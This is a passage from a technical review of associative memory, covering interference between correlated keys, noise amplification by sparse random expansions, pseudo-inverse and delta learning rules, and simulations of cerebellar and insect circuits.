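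When expanded codes serve as the keys of a linear associative memory, stored inputs similar to the query contribute to the answer. Their contribution is interference if their values differ from the query's correct value, and generalization if the values are the same. A memory with perfectly orthogonal codes would not generalize in this way. *Convergent multi-modular architecture for adaptive learning in Drosophila and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that different odours share few Kenyon cells and similar odours share more, and that sparse activity reduces interference between what the fly learns about different odours.

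### Noisy views of one stimulus

A drawback of a random expansion is that it amplifies accidental differences between inputs as much as meaningful ones. Two stimuli that call for different responses may have an overlap of 0.8, and so may two views of the same stimulus on different occasions. Any setting of the weights and threshold that separates the first pair separates the second by just as much.

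*Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (Babadi and Sompolinsky, 2014) analyses a model in which inputs come in clusters, one for each stimulus. The centre of a cluster is a random pattern in which about half the input units are active, and noisy views of the stimulus differ from the centre in randomly chosen bits. The noise level Δ runs from 0, for a perfect copy, to 1, for a view unrelated to its stimulus. At Δ = 0.2, one bit in ten flips. The expanded layer receives the input through random normal weights, and a fraction f of its units are active. A readout must learn to sort the stimuli into two arbitrary groups.

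If we write the bits as +1 and −1, a noisy view has an overlap of 1 − Δ with its centre. After the expansion, the noise level is 1 minus the centred overlap of the codes for the view and the centre. As shown above, the centred overlap of two codes is always smaller than the overlap of their inputs, so the expansion always raises the noise level as well as separating different stimuli.

According to the curve, the expansion raises a noise level of 0.2 to 0.41 when f = 0.5, to 0.53 when f = 0.05, and to 0.63 when f = 0.01. In a lecture on this work, Sompolinsky quotes a similar increase from 0.2 to about 0.6 and says that the amplification gets worse as the code gets sparser. At f = 0.05, two noisy views of the same stimulus share only about a third of their active units, although 82% of their input bits agree.

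The expansion amplifies small amounts of noise the most, in proportion to their size. Flipping one input bit in 200 replaces about 12% of the active units at f = 0.05. This happens because many active units are only just above the threshold, so a slight change in their input silences them. On average, an active unit exceeds the threshold by 0.80 standard deviations at f = 0.5, 0.42 at f = 0.05 and 0.34 at f = 0.01. In *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, their course slides on the paper, Mao and Ryali describe the same effect by saying that the units that change make up a larger share of the active ones in a sparser code.

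Babadi and Sompolinsky identified a further limit, set by the size of the input layer. The centres of the clusters are random, so their overlaps average 0, but in d dimensions they have a standard deviation of 1/√d. At f = 0.05, the curve has a slope of about 0.21 near ρ = 0, so roughly a fifth of each chance overlap carries over to the codes. With 100 input dimensions, the standard deviation of the codes' centred overlaps therefore stays at or above about 0.023, however many units the layer has. Truly random codes reach that value with about 1,900 units, so expanding to a million units does not reduce interference as much as using a million random units would.

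Sparser codes keep less of the overlap between their inputs, so the equivalent number of random units rises from about 250 at f = 0.5 to about 14,000 at f = 0.01. Sompolinsky describes the same effect in terms of directions. When 100 inputs feed 1,000 units, the threshold spreads the codes through all 1,000 dimensions, but they vary more along the leading 100 than random codes would.

Lowering f thus reduces the inherited overlaps but amplifies the noise. The table shows how these effects balance for a linear readout that stores the centres from a layer with 100 inputs and then receives views with a noise level of 0.2. Each entry is the number of stored stimuli at which the interference becomes as strong as the signal.

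| Code that the readout receives | 1,000 units | Unlimited units |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5 | 70 | 85 |
| f = 0.05 | 140 | 400 |
| f = 0.01 | 130 | 1,900 |

Reading the 100 inputs directly gives 64, so the random expansion helps despite the extra noise. With 1,000 units, the middle activity fraction does best. At any fixed f, adding units helps only to a limited extent, because the amplified noise and the inherited overlaps remain. Both results match those of Babadi and Sompolinsky, who found that random connections have an optimal activity fraction and that, with noisy inputs, the error levels off as the layer grows. Sompolinsky says that the error levels off for several types of trained readout, which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to fall to 0.

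The best activity fraction depends on the task, and it can be far from sparse. When Juny Pina and colleagues searched fractions from 0.025 to 0.5 for their gas classifier, they found that 0.5 worked best. Their sensors never had time to settle, so readings of the same gas varied a great deal. But with this dense code and fast learning, accuracy peaked after about 105 training exposures and then declined. They suspected interference, because the stored patterns for different gases overlapped more and more.

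### Learned connections

Babadi and Sompolinsky compared random connections with connections that reflect the clusters. To build the second kind, they assigned each stimulus a random sparse code in advance and stored the pairs in a linear associative memory, with the cluster centres as keys and the sparse codes as values, then applied a threshold to the output. Because the codes are random, those of different stimuli are nearly orthogonal even when their cluster centres are similar.

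A noisy view now recalls a weakened version of the assigned code plus some interference, and the threshold can restore the code if the signal is strong enough. At f = 0.01 and moderate noise, the output is almost free of noise. Sparse activity increased the noise with random connections, but it reduces the noise here because fewer stored codes interfere at each unit.

Krüppel and Tetzlaff repeated the comparison in a simulation with 1,000 input units, 10,000 units in the expanded layer, 1,000 stimuli and f = 0.001. Random connections amplified the noise at every level tested, while learned-style connections reduced it for noise levels up to about 0.45. A rough calculation gives the same limit. If a unit's own stimulus drives it with strength 1, the strongest of the other 999 stimuli drives it with about 0.1, and the threshold lies midway, at about 0.55. Noise of level Δ weakens the drive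 from the unit's own stimulus to 1 − Δ, which falls to the threshold when Δ is about 0.45.

The difference grows over successive layers. On the curve for random connections with f = 0.05, a noise level of 0.2 rises to 0.53 after one layer, 0.82 after two and 0.95 after three, when little of the stimulus is left. With learned connections, Sompolinsky reports that the noise can shrink from layer to layer until it disappears. Random connections can also work if a later stage reduces the noise. In one version of the model, learned connections among the expanded units pulled each noisy code back towards a stored one, much as a Hopfield network does.

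Mao and Ryali object that the comparison favours learned connections, because the rule for setting them requires knowing the centre of every cluster, which they argue is in some ways more detailed knowledge than the labels the readout has to learn. Krüppel and Tetzlaff addressed part of the problem by letting a network with random connections adjust itself. Connections between units active together grew stronger, and each unit shifted its threshold to keep its average activity at the target. After many presentations of noise-free stimuli, the network suppressed noise almost as well as one with connections set by the rule. It could also learn from slightly noisy stimuli, but heavy noise during learning prevented it from finding the clusters.

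## Theory of memories with correlated patterns

For any keys of length 1, the interference energy S of a linear memory is the sum of the squared overlaps between the key in use and all the others. The earlier calculations relied on independence only when they replaced each squared overlap with 1/d, its average for random vectors. The average squared overlap can be much larger than 1/d if all the keys share a component or vary mainly along a few directions. Even when the average is small, a few overlaps can be large, as when keys come in clusters.

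### A component that every key shares

Suppose each key mixes a fixed vector s with its own random vector r_i, where both have length 1 and are perpendicular:

k_i = √ρ s + √(1−ρ) r_i.

The shared part adds ρ to the overlap of every pair, and the random parts add about ±(1−ρ)/√d. The average energy is therefore

S ≈ (n−1) × (ρ² + (1−ρ)²/d).

Increasing d shrinks only the second term, so S stays at about nρ² however large d is. For n = 100, d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.3, the first term is 8.9 and the second is 0.05. S is about 9, compared with 0.1 for independent keys, and the cosine between the answer and the wanted value is 0.32 instead of 0.95. At this ρ, the interference becomes as strong as the signal at about 12 pairs, whatever the dimension.

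Whether this ruins recall depends on the readout. The right value comes back with strength 1 and each wrong one with about 0.3, so a system that picks the best match among orthogonal values still succeeds. With random values in d dimensions, the leaked values add up to nearly the same vector for every cue, and that vector happens to favour some candidates over others. A wrong value then scores 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3√(n/d). The strongest wrong value catches up with the right one when

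n ln n = d(1−ρ)²/(2ρ²).

For d = 1,000, this gives about 450 pairs, compared with 46,500 for independent keys. The limit now grows roughly in proportion to d instead of d².

Patterns in Hopfield networks usually share a component because they are biased, meaning that +1 and −1 are not equally common. If a fraction p of the entries are +1, two random patterns have an average overlap of (2p−1)². *Dynamic Manifold Hopfield Networks for Context-Dependent Associative Memory* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests recall from noisy cues at several values of p, with one stored pattern for every five units. The "modern" network in its comparison is a dense associative memory with an exponential rule.

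| Share of +1 entries | Average overlap | Correct recalls, Hopfield | Correct recalls, modern Hopfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 81% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 46% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 3% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0% | 0% |

An average overlap of 0.04 nearly halves the success rate of the ordinary network. The network with the steep readout still works at much higher bias, but it also fails when the bias is large enough. Neither network recalled any images of handwritten digits at this load. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) also reports low recall at large correlations for networks with steep readouts that recall patterns in order.

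Correlations build up less when they come from a homogeneous Markov chain, in which each pattern depends directly only on the one before. Löwe (1998), in *On the Storage Capacity of Hopfield Models with Correlated Patterns*, proved that the standard Hopfield network then keeps a capacity proportional to d, or to d/ln d if recall must be exact. If neighbouring patterns overlap by 0.3, patterns two steps apart overlap by 0.09 and those three steps apart by 0.027. The squares of a pattern's overlaps with those before and after it add up to at most about 0.2, however long the chain is. These correlations therefore add only a bounded amount to S beyond the usual n/d, while the contribution from a component common to all patterns keeps growing as patterns are added.

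### Variance concentrated in a few directions

Centring the data removes a shared component, but the overlaps can remain large. Let x and y be two independent draws from data with mean 0, and choose axes along the principal directions of the data, so that different coordinates are uncorrelated. If λ_k is the variance along axis k, the squared length of a vector averages Σλ_k. The dot product is

x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d.

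When we square this sum, the cross terms average 0 because different coordinates are uncorrelated. Each remaining term x_k²y_k² averages λ_k × λ_k, so

mean of (x · y)² / (mean squared length)² = Σλ_k² / (Σλ_k)² = 1/D,

where D is the effective dimension. If the vectors all have about the same length, the left-hand side is their mean squared overlap. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√D. It equals 1/√d only when the data vary equally in all d directions.

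Suppose d = 1,000, with ten directions sharing 90% of the variance equally and the other 990 sharing the remaining 10% equally. The ten large variances are 0.09 each, and their squares add up to 0.081, while the squares of the small ones add only 0.00001. This gives D = 1/0.081, or about 12.3, and a typical overlap of 0.28 instead of 0.03. A hundred stored keys then have an interference energy of 99/12.3, or about 8, which is almost as bad as with a shared overlap of 0.3. Adding coordinates does not help if the same ten directions still hold 90% of the variance, because D then cannot exceed 12.35 at any d.

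The shared component is a special case of this formula. If we don't centre the patterns, s counts as one more direction, with a mean square of ρ, and ρ = 0.3 gives an effective dimension of 11. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls D the participation ratio and distinguishes its uncentred and centred versions. The uncentred version applies to a memory that stores raw patterns.

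Word embeddings behave as the derivation predicts. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024), the overlaps of embeddings rescaled to have equal variance in every direction closely followed a normal distribution with variance 1/d. According to the same paper, the variance of the overlaps should be larger for embeddings that are only centred, and the inverse of that variance can serve as an effective dimension. For the language-model embeddings mentioned earlier, which have about 16 effective dimensions, a typical overlap would be about 0.25.

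Estimates of D from small samples come out too low. Chun and colleagues show that a measurement with P stimuli and Q recorded neurons gives roughly

1/D_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/D.

With 100 stimuli and 100 neurons, a population with a true D of 100 would appear to have a D of 33. The 1/P term arises because the standard formula includes each pattern's overlap with itself, which does not contribute to interference. The corrected estimator avoids this error and the corresponding one for neurons by averaging only over products of distinct stimuli and distinct neurons.

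### Clusters of close relatives

The average overlap across all pairs can be small even when a few overlaps are very large. Suppose a memory holds 1,000 keys in 1,000 dimensions, in 100 clusters of ten. Keys in the same cluster overlap by 0.8, and keys in different clusters are effectively independent. The average overlap across all pairs is 0.007, and the root mean square is only 0.08. But S is 6.7, and 5.8 of that comes from the nine other keys in the same cluster.

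Those nine are also the only ones likely to be mistaken for the right value. If the values are random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the right value scores about 1, its nine relatives about 0.8 and everything else about 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.08. One of the relatives scores highest in about 18% of recalls, whereas an unrelated value almost never does. More dimensions help to pick the right value, because the standard deviation shrinks while the gap of 0.2 between the right value and its relatives stays the same. They hardly improve the accuracy of the answer itself, since the 5.8 does not depend on d.

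A Hopfield network with the same clusters loses the differences between patterns in a cluster. When a pattern differs from its cluster's usual sign at some unit, it pushes that unit towards the correct sign with strength 1, but the nine other patterns in the cluster push the unit the other way with a combined strength of about 6. The unit flips, and the network settles near the cluster's common prototype. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) describes this as neighbouring attractors merging into one.

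### Subtracting each unit's average

These failures come from the product rule. As the two-pair example showed, orthogonal keys are sufficient but not necessary for clean recall, because a different rule can correct for the overlaps between keys.

A shared component is the easiest to deal with because centring the keys removes it, as it did for on–off codes. In the first example, centring brings the energy back from 9 to 0.1. The *covariance rule* does this within the connections, by strengthening a connection only to the extent that two units are active together more often than chance would predict from their separate activity rates.

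Kropff and Treves (2007), in *Uninformative memories will prevail*, worked out which averages matter. In their model each neuron has a popularity a_j, the share of stored patterns in which it is active. The standard rule for sparse patterns subtracts the overall activity fraction f from every neuron. When popularities differ, the interference that reaches neuron i then has a nonzero average, proportional to

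(n−1) × (a_i − f) × Σ (a_j − f), summed over the active neurons that connect to i.

This average grows with every stored pattern. Subtracting the neuron's own popularity at either end of the connection makes one of the factors 0, so Kropff and Treves subtract it only at the sending end. The remaining interference fluctuates around 0 with a variance proportional to the number of patterns per connection, as it does for independent patterns.

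They tested both rules on patterns generated by a hierarchical algorithm that gives related patterns common features, and measured how many patterns a network could store while still recalling 70% of them. With their rule, this number grew in proportion to the number of connections per neuron, but with the standard rule it fell towards 0 in the largest networks.

In the corrected network, the number of connections a memory needs grows with the average of a_j(1−a_j) over its active neurons, so memories that rely on widely shared neurons are lost first when connections die. Kropff and Treves suggest that this explains why some patients lose concepts of living things before those of tools.

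The proof assumes that different neurons are statistically independent. Data that vary mainly along ten directions violate this assumption because many neurons rise and fall together. Subtracting averages does not change the typical overlap of 0.28 or separate the members of a cluster.

### Rules that take the overlaps into account

The *pseudo-inverse rule*, which gives the matrix that Kohonen used for overlapping keys, handles all three kinds of correlation. Let G be the table of dot products between the keys. In place of the products of values and keys, the rule stores

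M = Σ v_i (G⁻¹)_ij k_jᵀ, summed over all i and j.

Presenting a stored key produces one column of G, and the inverse G⁻¹ turns that column into a 1 for the right value and 0 for all the others. Recall is therefore exact whatever the angles between the keys, as long as the inverse exists. It exists when no key is a weighted sum of the others, so there can be at most d keys. In the clustered example, the memory would return all 1,000 values without error.

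*Associative recall of memory without errors* (1987) studies this rule in a Hopfield-type network. A state's energy in this network is its squared distance from the span of the stored patterns, so every stored pattern has the lowest possible energy whenever fewer than d patterns are stored. Venkatesh and Psaltis (1989), in *Linear and Logarithmic Capacities in Associative Neural Networks*, take a similar approach by designing the matrix around its eigenvalues. This raises the capacity for exact recall of random patterns from d/(4 ln d) to a constant multiple of d.

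The disadvantage, as in the two-pair example, is that each connection depends on all the stored keys. *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (2024) objects that the pseudo-inverse must be recomputed from scratch for every new pattern. That is true of the plain formula, but Venkatesh and Psaltis developed recursive procedures that add patterns one at a time. Even with these procedures, updating a synapse would require information about activity elsewhere in the network.

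The *delta rule*, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960, needs only the current pair and the memory's own output. It compares what the memory returns for a key with the value it should return, and stores the difference:

M ← M + (v − Mk)kᵀ, for keys of length 1.

If two keys again have an overlap of 0.5, the memory returns 0.5v₁ for the second key after the first pair is stored, so the rule writes v₂ − 0.5v₁ at that key. The second key now gives exactly v₂, but the correction also changes the output for the first key to 0.75v₁ + 0.5v₂. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes the same effect in language models that use this rule, where a correction changes the values stored at every key that overlaps with the current one. The variant it proposes makes interference proportional to the overlap of the keys times the overlap of the values, so orthogonal keys or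 orthogonal values are enough to prevent it.

Further passes through the two pairs remove the leak, because each one multiplies the error by ρ², or 0.25 here, and the matrix converges to the pseudo-inverse. Danforth (1991), in *Total Recall in Distributive Associative Memories*, found a similar equivalence between repeated error correction and a one-step inverse rule for very large memories. Convergence is slow when the keys are similar. At an overlap of 0.99, reducing the error to 1% takes about 230 passes.

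*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reviews a family of language models that use a changing matrix of connections as short-term memory and differ mainly in the rule that updates it. After a single pass through a text, a delta-rule memory still has errors from overlapping keys, and these errors are smallest for the most recent items.

### What exact recall costs

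The pseudo-inverse gives exact answers only to exact cues. With two keys at overlap ρ, the weights that read out the first value are

w = (k₁ − ρk₂) / (1 − ρ²).

They give 1 for k₁ and 0 for k₂. Random noise in the cue reaches the output multiplied by the length of w, so the noise variance grows by a factor of

|w|² = 1/(1 − ρ²).

This happens because w must be perpendicular to k₂, so it can contain only the part of k₁ that is perpendicular to k₂. That part has a squared length of 1 − ρ² and must be scaled up by 1/(1 − ρ²) to restore the full response to k₁. This factor is 1.33 at an overlap of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99.

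With many keys, the usable part of each key is the part outside the span of all the others. For random keys, that part has a squared length of about 1 − n/d, so the noise variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − n/d), which is 2 at half load and grows without bound as n approaches d. In simulations of up to 400 units, *Associative recall of memory without errors* found that the distance from which a pattern attracts damaged cues falls steadily to 0 as n approaches d, so at that limit the network recalls a pattern only if the cue is already complete and correct.

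Correlated keys use up this margin much sooner. A hundred random keys in 1,000 dimensions increase the noise variance by 11%. If ten directions hold 90% of the keys' variance, the other keys span those directions, and only about a tenth of each key's squared length lies outside that span. The noise variance then grows about tenfold.

The tradeoff can still be worthwhile. The table compares the two rules when the cue contains noise as strong as the key, spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions. Each entry is the total squared error in an answer whose correct part has length 1.

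| Stored keys | Product rule | Pseudo-inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 100, with ten directions holding 90% of the variance | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| 900 random | 1.8 | 8.9 |

The pseudo-inverse cuts the error by a factor of eight for the correlated keys, but it increases the error for 900 random keys because it removes a modest amount of interference and adds a lot of noise.

Another option is to change the memories. In *Partial annealing and pattern decorrelation in associative neural networks* (2026), the stored patterns drift slowly towards less correlated versions. In simulations with strongly biased patterns, these networks recovered from more damage to the cue than networks with the pseudo-inverse. However, they store altered patterns, which is a drawback when the original details matter.

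### The limit for any set of connections

Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns the best possible connections could store, whatever rule produces them. Each output unit then has its own problem, which is to find d weights that give its total input the right sign for all n keys. If no d of the keys lie in a smaller subspace, the number of different sign assignments that some choice of weights can produce is

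2 × Σ (n−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d − 1.

At n = 2d this is exactly half of all 2ⁿ assignments. For large d, almost every assignment is possible when n is below 2d and almost none when it is above, so the capacity for random patterns is 2d. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) notes that good algorithms can reach this limit. Networks whose connections must be the same in both directions have a lower capacity, which *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* gives as d.

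The count does not depend on the angles between the keys, so each unit can store up to 2d random outputs even when the keys are tightly clustered. The weights may then leave so little margin, however, that slight noise in a cue changes the output.

In a Hopfield network the outputs are the patterns themselves, so correlation affects them too. Gardner (1987) calculated the limit for biased patterns and found that it increases with the correlation between them, because each biased pattern, like a sparse one, contains less information, so more of them could fit into the same connections. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) remarks that a Hopfield network with the usual rule has difficulty using this extra capacity. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, such a network recalled nothing when 10% of the entries were +1, even at a tenth of the lower limit Gardner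 found for unbiased patterns.

Li and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of damaged and intact patterns. With two patterns per unit, it recalled 70% of these strongly biased patterns and 77% of the handwritten digits. Gardner's limit does not apply directly to this network, because its connections change with the cue. The comparison still shows that the patterns are not inherently impossible to store.

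Gardner's result for correlated patterns applies only when the units are biased but otherwise independent. It does not imply that clustering or a low effective dimension makes patterns easier to store.

### A benchmark of seven local rules

A synapse probably cannot compute an inverse matrix, so it matters how well simpler rules work. Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction*, compared seven rules that use only how often each of two units is active and how often both are active together. They presented every pattern to each network once. They defined capacity as the largest number of patterns at which 90% of recalls from damaged cues were free of errors.

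The correlation test used networks of 400 units, with 20 active in each pattern. Lansner and colleagues generated correlated patterns with a method from Minai's *Covariance Learning of Correlated Patterns in Competitive Networks* (1997). Raising a parameter above 0, the value for independent patterns, makes some units active in more patterns than others and makes units depend on one another. The researchers divided each rule's capacity by its capacity for independent patterns, then fitted a line to the first four points to measure how steeply this ratio fell.

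The "correlation resistance" score is the inverse of that slope, so a rule with twice the score lost capacity half as fast. In the table, p_i is the share of patterns in which unit i is active, p_ij is the share in which units i and j are both active, and f is the activity fraction.

| Rule | Connection from i to j | Capacity for independent patterns (Hebb = 1) | Rate of loss with correlation (presynaptic covariance = 1) |
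|---|---|---|---|
| Willshaw | 1 if p_ij > 0, otherwise 0 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Hebb | p_ij | 1 | 5.6 |
| Sparse Hopfield | p_ij − f(p_i + p_j) + f² | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Covariance | p_ij − p_i p_j | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Bayesian (BCP) | log of p_ij/(p_i p_j) | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian (BOMs) | log odds ratio of joint activity | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Presynaptic covariance | (p_ij − p_i p_j)/p_i | 2.1 | 1 |

The sparse Hopfield and covariance rules are identical when all units are equally popular, because p_i and p_j then both equal f. This explains their equal capacity for independent patterns. With correlated patterns, subtracting each unit's own average instead of a common one slowed the loss of capacity by more than a quarter, in line with Kropff and Treves's analysis. Capacity fell fastest under the Hebb and Willshaw rules, which subtract nothing.

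Minai's presynaptic covariance rule also divides by the activity of the sending unit, i, so the weight is the amount by which activity in i raises the probability of activity in j. Its capacity fell most slowly as correlation increased, and at the higher correlations it stored more patterns than the Bayesian rules, although they had stored many more at the lowest correlations. The rules ranked the same in networks divided into 20 modules with one active unit each, but there the Bayesian rules came within about 15% of the capacity of Minai's.

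Lansner and colleagues also tested clusters directly by training the networks on distorted copies of prototypes without showing the prototypes themselves. A network succeeded if it merged the copies and returned the prototype. The Willshaw rule failed completely because a single chance coincidence permanently switches on a connection. Most of the other rules needed only about five copies per prototype to reach 90% correct recall. When there were few prototypes, the Bayesian rules more often kept individual copies as separate memories, which counted as errors in this test but would be correct for a memory of single events.

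## Simulated brain circuits given correlated inputs

The output-overlap curve describes an idealized layer in which every cell has its own random connections to all the inputs. Real cells connect to only some of the inputs, neighbouring cells share some of them, and the inputs are often correlated. Simulations can vary these features one at a time. In most of the simulations described here, cells with few connections work better, but the results differ on how much sparse activity helps.

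### A model of the cerebellum's input layer

For *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver modelled a ball of cerebellar tissue 80 micrometres across, with about 180 mossy-fibre terminals and 480 granule cells. Each granule cell connects to a fixed number of terminals, chosen at random from those about 15 micrometres away, the average length of its dendrites. Real granule cells connect to about four terminals, and the researchers varied this number in the model.

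Each terminal is either on or off. The correlation between two terminals falls along a bell curve as the distance between them increases, and the width of this curve is the correlation radius. At a radius of 0, the terminals are independent. At a radius of 20 micrometres, two terminals 20 micrometres apart have a correlation of about 0.6.

A granule cell adds up its inputs, scaled so that the largest possible total is always 4, and subtracts a threshold of 3. If the result is positive, the cell outputs it; otherwise it outputs 0. A cell with four connections therefore responds only when all four terminals are active, as in the groups of four used earlier to illustrate Marr's theory. A cell with 16 connections needs at least 13 active terminals.

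To measure the benefit, the researchers randomly assigned 640 input patterns to ten classes and trained a simple classifier to sort them. The classifier took its input either directly from the terminals or from the granule cells. The researchers defined learning speed as 1 divided by the number of passes through the patterns the classifier needed to reduce its error to a set level.

With a correlation radius of 20 micrometres, the granule cells made learning up to eight times faster. The gain was largest when each cell had two to five connections and many terminals were active. With 16 connections per cell, learning was slower than from the raw input. The gain increased with the correlation radius up to about 15 micrometres and then levelled off. The granule cells also sped up learning from independent inputs, again most with about four connections per cell, so the layer does more than remove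 correlations from its input.

### How wiring adds correlations and a threshold removes them

When many cells rise and fall together, the layer has a low effective dimension, so its patterns overlap more. Shared connections create such correlations even when the inputs are independent. For example, if two cells have four connections each and share one input, their summed inputs have a correlation of 0.25. Sharing becomes more common as the number of connections per cell grows. If cells drew their inputs from all 180 terminals, the average correlation between two cells' summed inputs would be 4/180, or 0.02, with four connections per cell and 0.09 with 16. Neighbouring cells in the model would have a higher correlation because they draw on the same nearby terminals. If every cell contacted every terminal, all cells would behave identically.

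Summing also amplifies correlations that are already in the input. If every pair of inputs has a correlation c, the totals of two cells with K connections each and no inputs in common have a correlation of

Kc / (1 + (K − 1)c).

When the inputs are summed, their independent parts partly cancel while their common part accumulates. For c = 0.1, the correlation between the totals is 0.31 with four connections and 0.64 with 16.

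A threshold reduces these correlations. Suppose each terminal has an independent 50% chance of being active. Two cells have four connections each, one of them shared, and each cell fires only if all four of its terminals are active. Their outputs then have a correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for their totals. Both cells fire only when all seven terminals are active, so their totals often rise together without both cells firing.

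If the totals are normally distributed, the output-overlap curve shows how much the threshold reduces the correlation between cells. The curve applies to two cells compared across many inputs just as it does to two inputs compared across many cells. With a threshold that 5% of totals exceed, the correlation of 0.31 falls to 0.10, the same as the correlation between the inputs. The correlation of 0.64 falls only to 0.31, so the cells with 16 connections are still three times as correlated as their inputs.

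Cayco-Gajic and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. They measured correlation across the whole population by comparing the longest axis of the cloud of activity patterns with the sum of all its axes. When the terminals were correlated, sparsely wired granule cells were often less correlated than the terminals by this measure, but only if the granule cells had a threshold.

The average correlation between pairs of cells did not show this improvement. Small correlations spread over hundreds of cells can stretch the cloud in one direction, and an average over pairs does not capture how they combine. When input correlations were strong, detecting the decorrelation required more than half of the cells.

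### Which change speeds up learning?

Sparse activity was a poor predictor of learning speed. Layers with four and 16 connections per cell were on average about equally sparse, but one helped learning and the other hindered it. Increasing the correlation radius made the granule-cell code less sparse relative to its input, yet the gain in learning speed increased. The code became less sparse because correlated inputs are more often active at the same time. If half the terminals are active, all four inputs to a cell with four connections are active 6% of the time when they are independent, and up to 50% when they are perfectly correlated.

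The total variance of the cells' activity, used here to measure expansion, was a better predictor. With independent inputs and four connections per cell, the granule cells' total variance was about 0.7 times the terminals' when half the terminals were active, and 4.4 times when 80% were. This fits the larger gains at high input activity. But predictions of performance from total variance were too low for sparsely wired networks and too high for densely wired ones, especially with correlated inputs.

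To isolate the effect of correlations, the researchers swapped individual cells' responses between patterns until the granule cells were exactly as correlated as the terminals. This shuffling preserved each cell's mean and variance and the layer's sparsity. With the shuffled activity, learning was fast at every number of connections. By comparison, the original correlations made learning up to 20 times slower in densely wired networks, while decorrelation made it up to four times faster in sparsely wired ones.

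This is strong evidence that correlations affected learning in the model. The evidence for expansion is weaker because the classifier used a fixed learning rate, so it took larger steps when its inputs varied more. Some of the benefit of a larger total variance may therefore come from the scale of the activity, which has no effect on overlaps. The shuffling test avoids this problem because it leaves the variances unchanged.

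Raising the threshold strengthened decorrelation but reduced the total variance, so very sparse activity made learning worse. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues concluded that granule cells do not need the extreme sparseness, below 5% active, that Marr and Albus envisioned. A more detailed version of the model, with noisy spikes, gave the same ranking of wiring schemes. Active terminals fired at 50 spikes a second and the classifier counted granule-cell spikes over 30 milliseconds, so each active terminal contributed about 1.5 spikes on average. Learning from the granule-cell spikes was still up to four times faster than learning from the raw input.

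### Effective dimension and the number of cells

The number of connections also limits how much a layer gains from extra cells. For M cells with equal variance, the effective dimension D of the layer, computed from eigenvalues as before, satisfies

1/D = 1/M + (1 − 1/M) r²,

where r² is the average squared correlation between different cells. Adding cells shrinks the first term but leaves r² unchanged, so D levels off at 1/r². Chun and colleagues' correction for recording too few neurons has a similar form.

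With 180 independent inputs and cells that have no threshold, the ceiling on D is 171 for four connections per cell, 80 for 16, and about 9 for 60. If half the inputs are active, adding a threshold that requires all four of a cell's inputs to be active raises the ceiling from 171 to about 2,100. With 480 cells, this threshold raises D from 126 to about 390, more than twice the number of inputs.

Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues analysed this relationship in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity* (2017), and Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues summarize the result for the cerebellum in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (2023). Effective dimension increases with the number of granule cells per mossy fibre but saturates near the anatomical ratio of about 30, when roughly 10% of the cells are active. If the total number of synapses is fixed, having more cells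 means fewer connections per cell, and about four connections per cell works best.

These calculations assumed uncorrelated inputs, as does the model in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* that predicts how many inputs a fly's Kenyon cells should receive. Few connections per cell can therefore be best even without correlated inputs, which agrees with the gain that Cayco-Gajic and colleagues found at a correlation radius of 0.

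Locusts seem to be an exception, because each of their Kenyon cells receives input from nearly half of the available neurons. *Effect of Circuit Structure on Odor Representation in the Insect Olfactory System* notes that this arrangement maximizes the difference between the inputs to any two cells. However, two such cells share about half of their inputs, so their summed inputs have a correlation of about 0.5 if the individual inputs are independent.

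Inhibition could remove this shared part. If an inhibitory neuron subtracts the average input from every cell, the average squared correlation between totals becomes 1/(N − 1) for N independent inputs, whatever the number of connections. So the advantage of few connections depends partly on inhibition. But the advantage did not disappear in the cerebellar model when Cayco-Gajic and colleagues imitated inhibition by adding a threshold that rose with network activity.

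### The best activity fraction depends on the task

Xie and colleagues asked how active the expanded layer should be for different kinds of learning. In one task, 10,000 cells received random patterns that depended on 50 variables. A readout learned to sort 1,000 of these patterns into two arbitrary categories and was then tested on noisy copies of them. The best fraction of active cells was below 0.1, and it stayed below 0.1 when the researchers changed the number of patterns, the amount of noise or the number of variables.

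In the other task, the readout learned a continuous function of three variables from 30 examples and had to predict its value at new points. For slowly varying functions, the best activity fraction was much higher. The difference between tasks was largest with few training examples.

The output-overlap curve helps explain this result. Two inputs that are 60 degrees apart have codes with a centred overlap of 0.33 when half the cells are active, but 0.12 when 1% are. More of what is learned about one input therefore transfers to the other when activity is dense, which helps in learning smooth functions but hurts in learning arbitrary labels.

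Xie and colleagues made this precise by splitting the target function into components that vary at different rates, much as a sound can be split into frequencies. The expected error is

C₁ × Σ [c_k / (C₂ + λ_k)]²,

where c_k is the strength of component k in the target and λ_k measures how strongly the layer's code represents that component. C₁ and C₂ are the same for all components. Dense activity gives relatively more weight to slowly varying components, and sparse activity gives more to rapidly varying ones. Random categories require rapid variation because neighbouring inputs can have unrelated labels.

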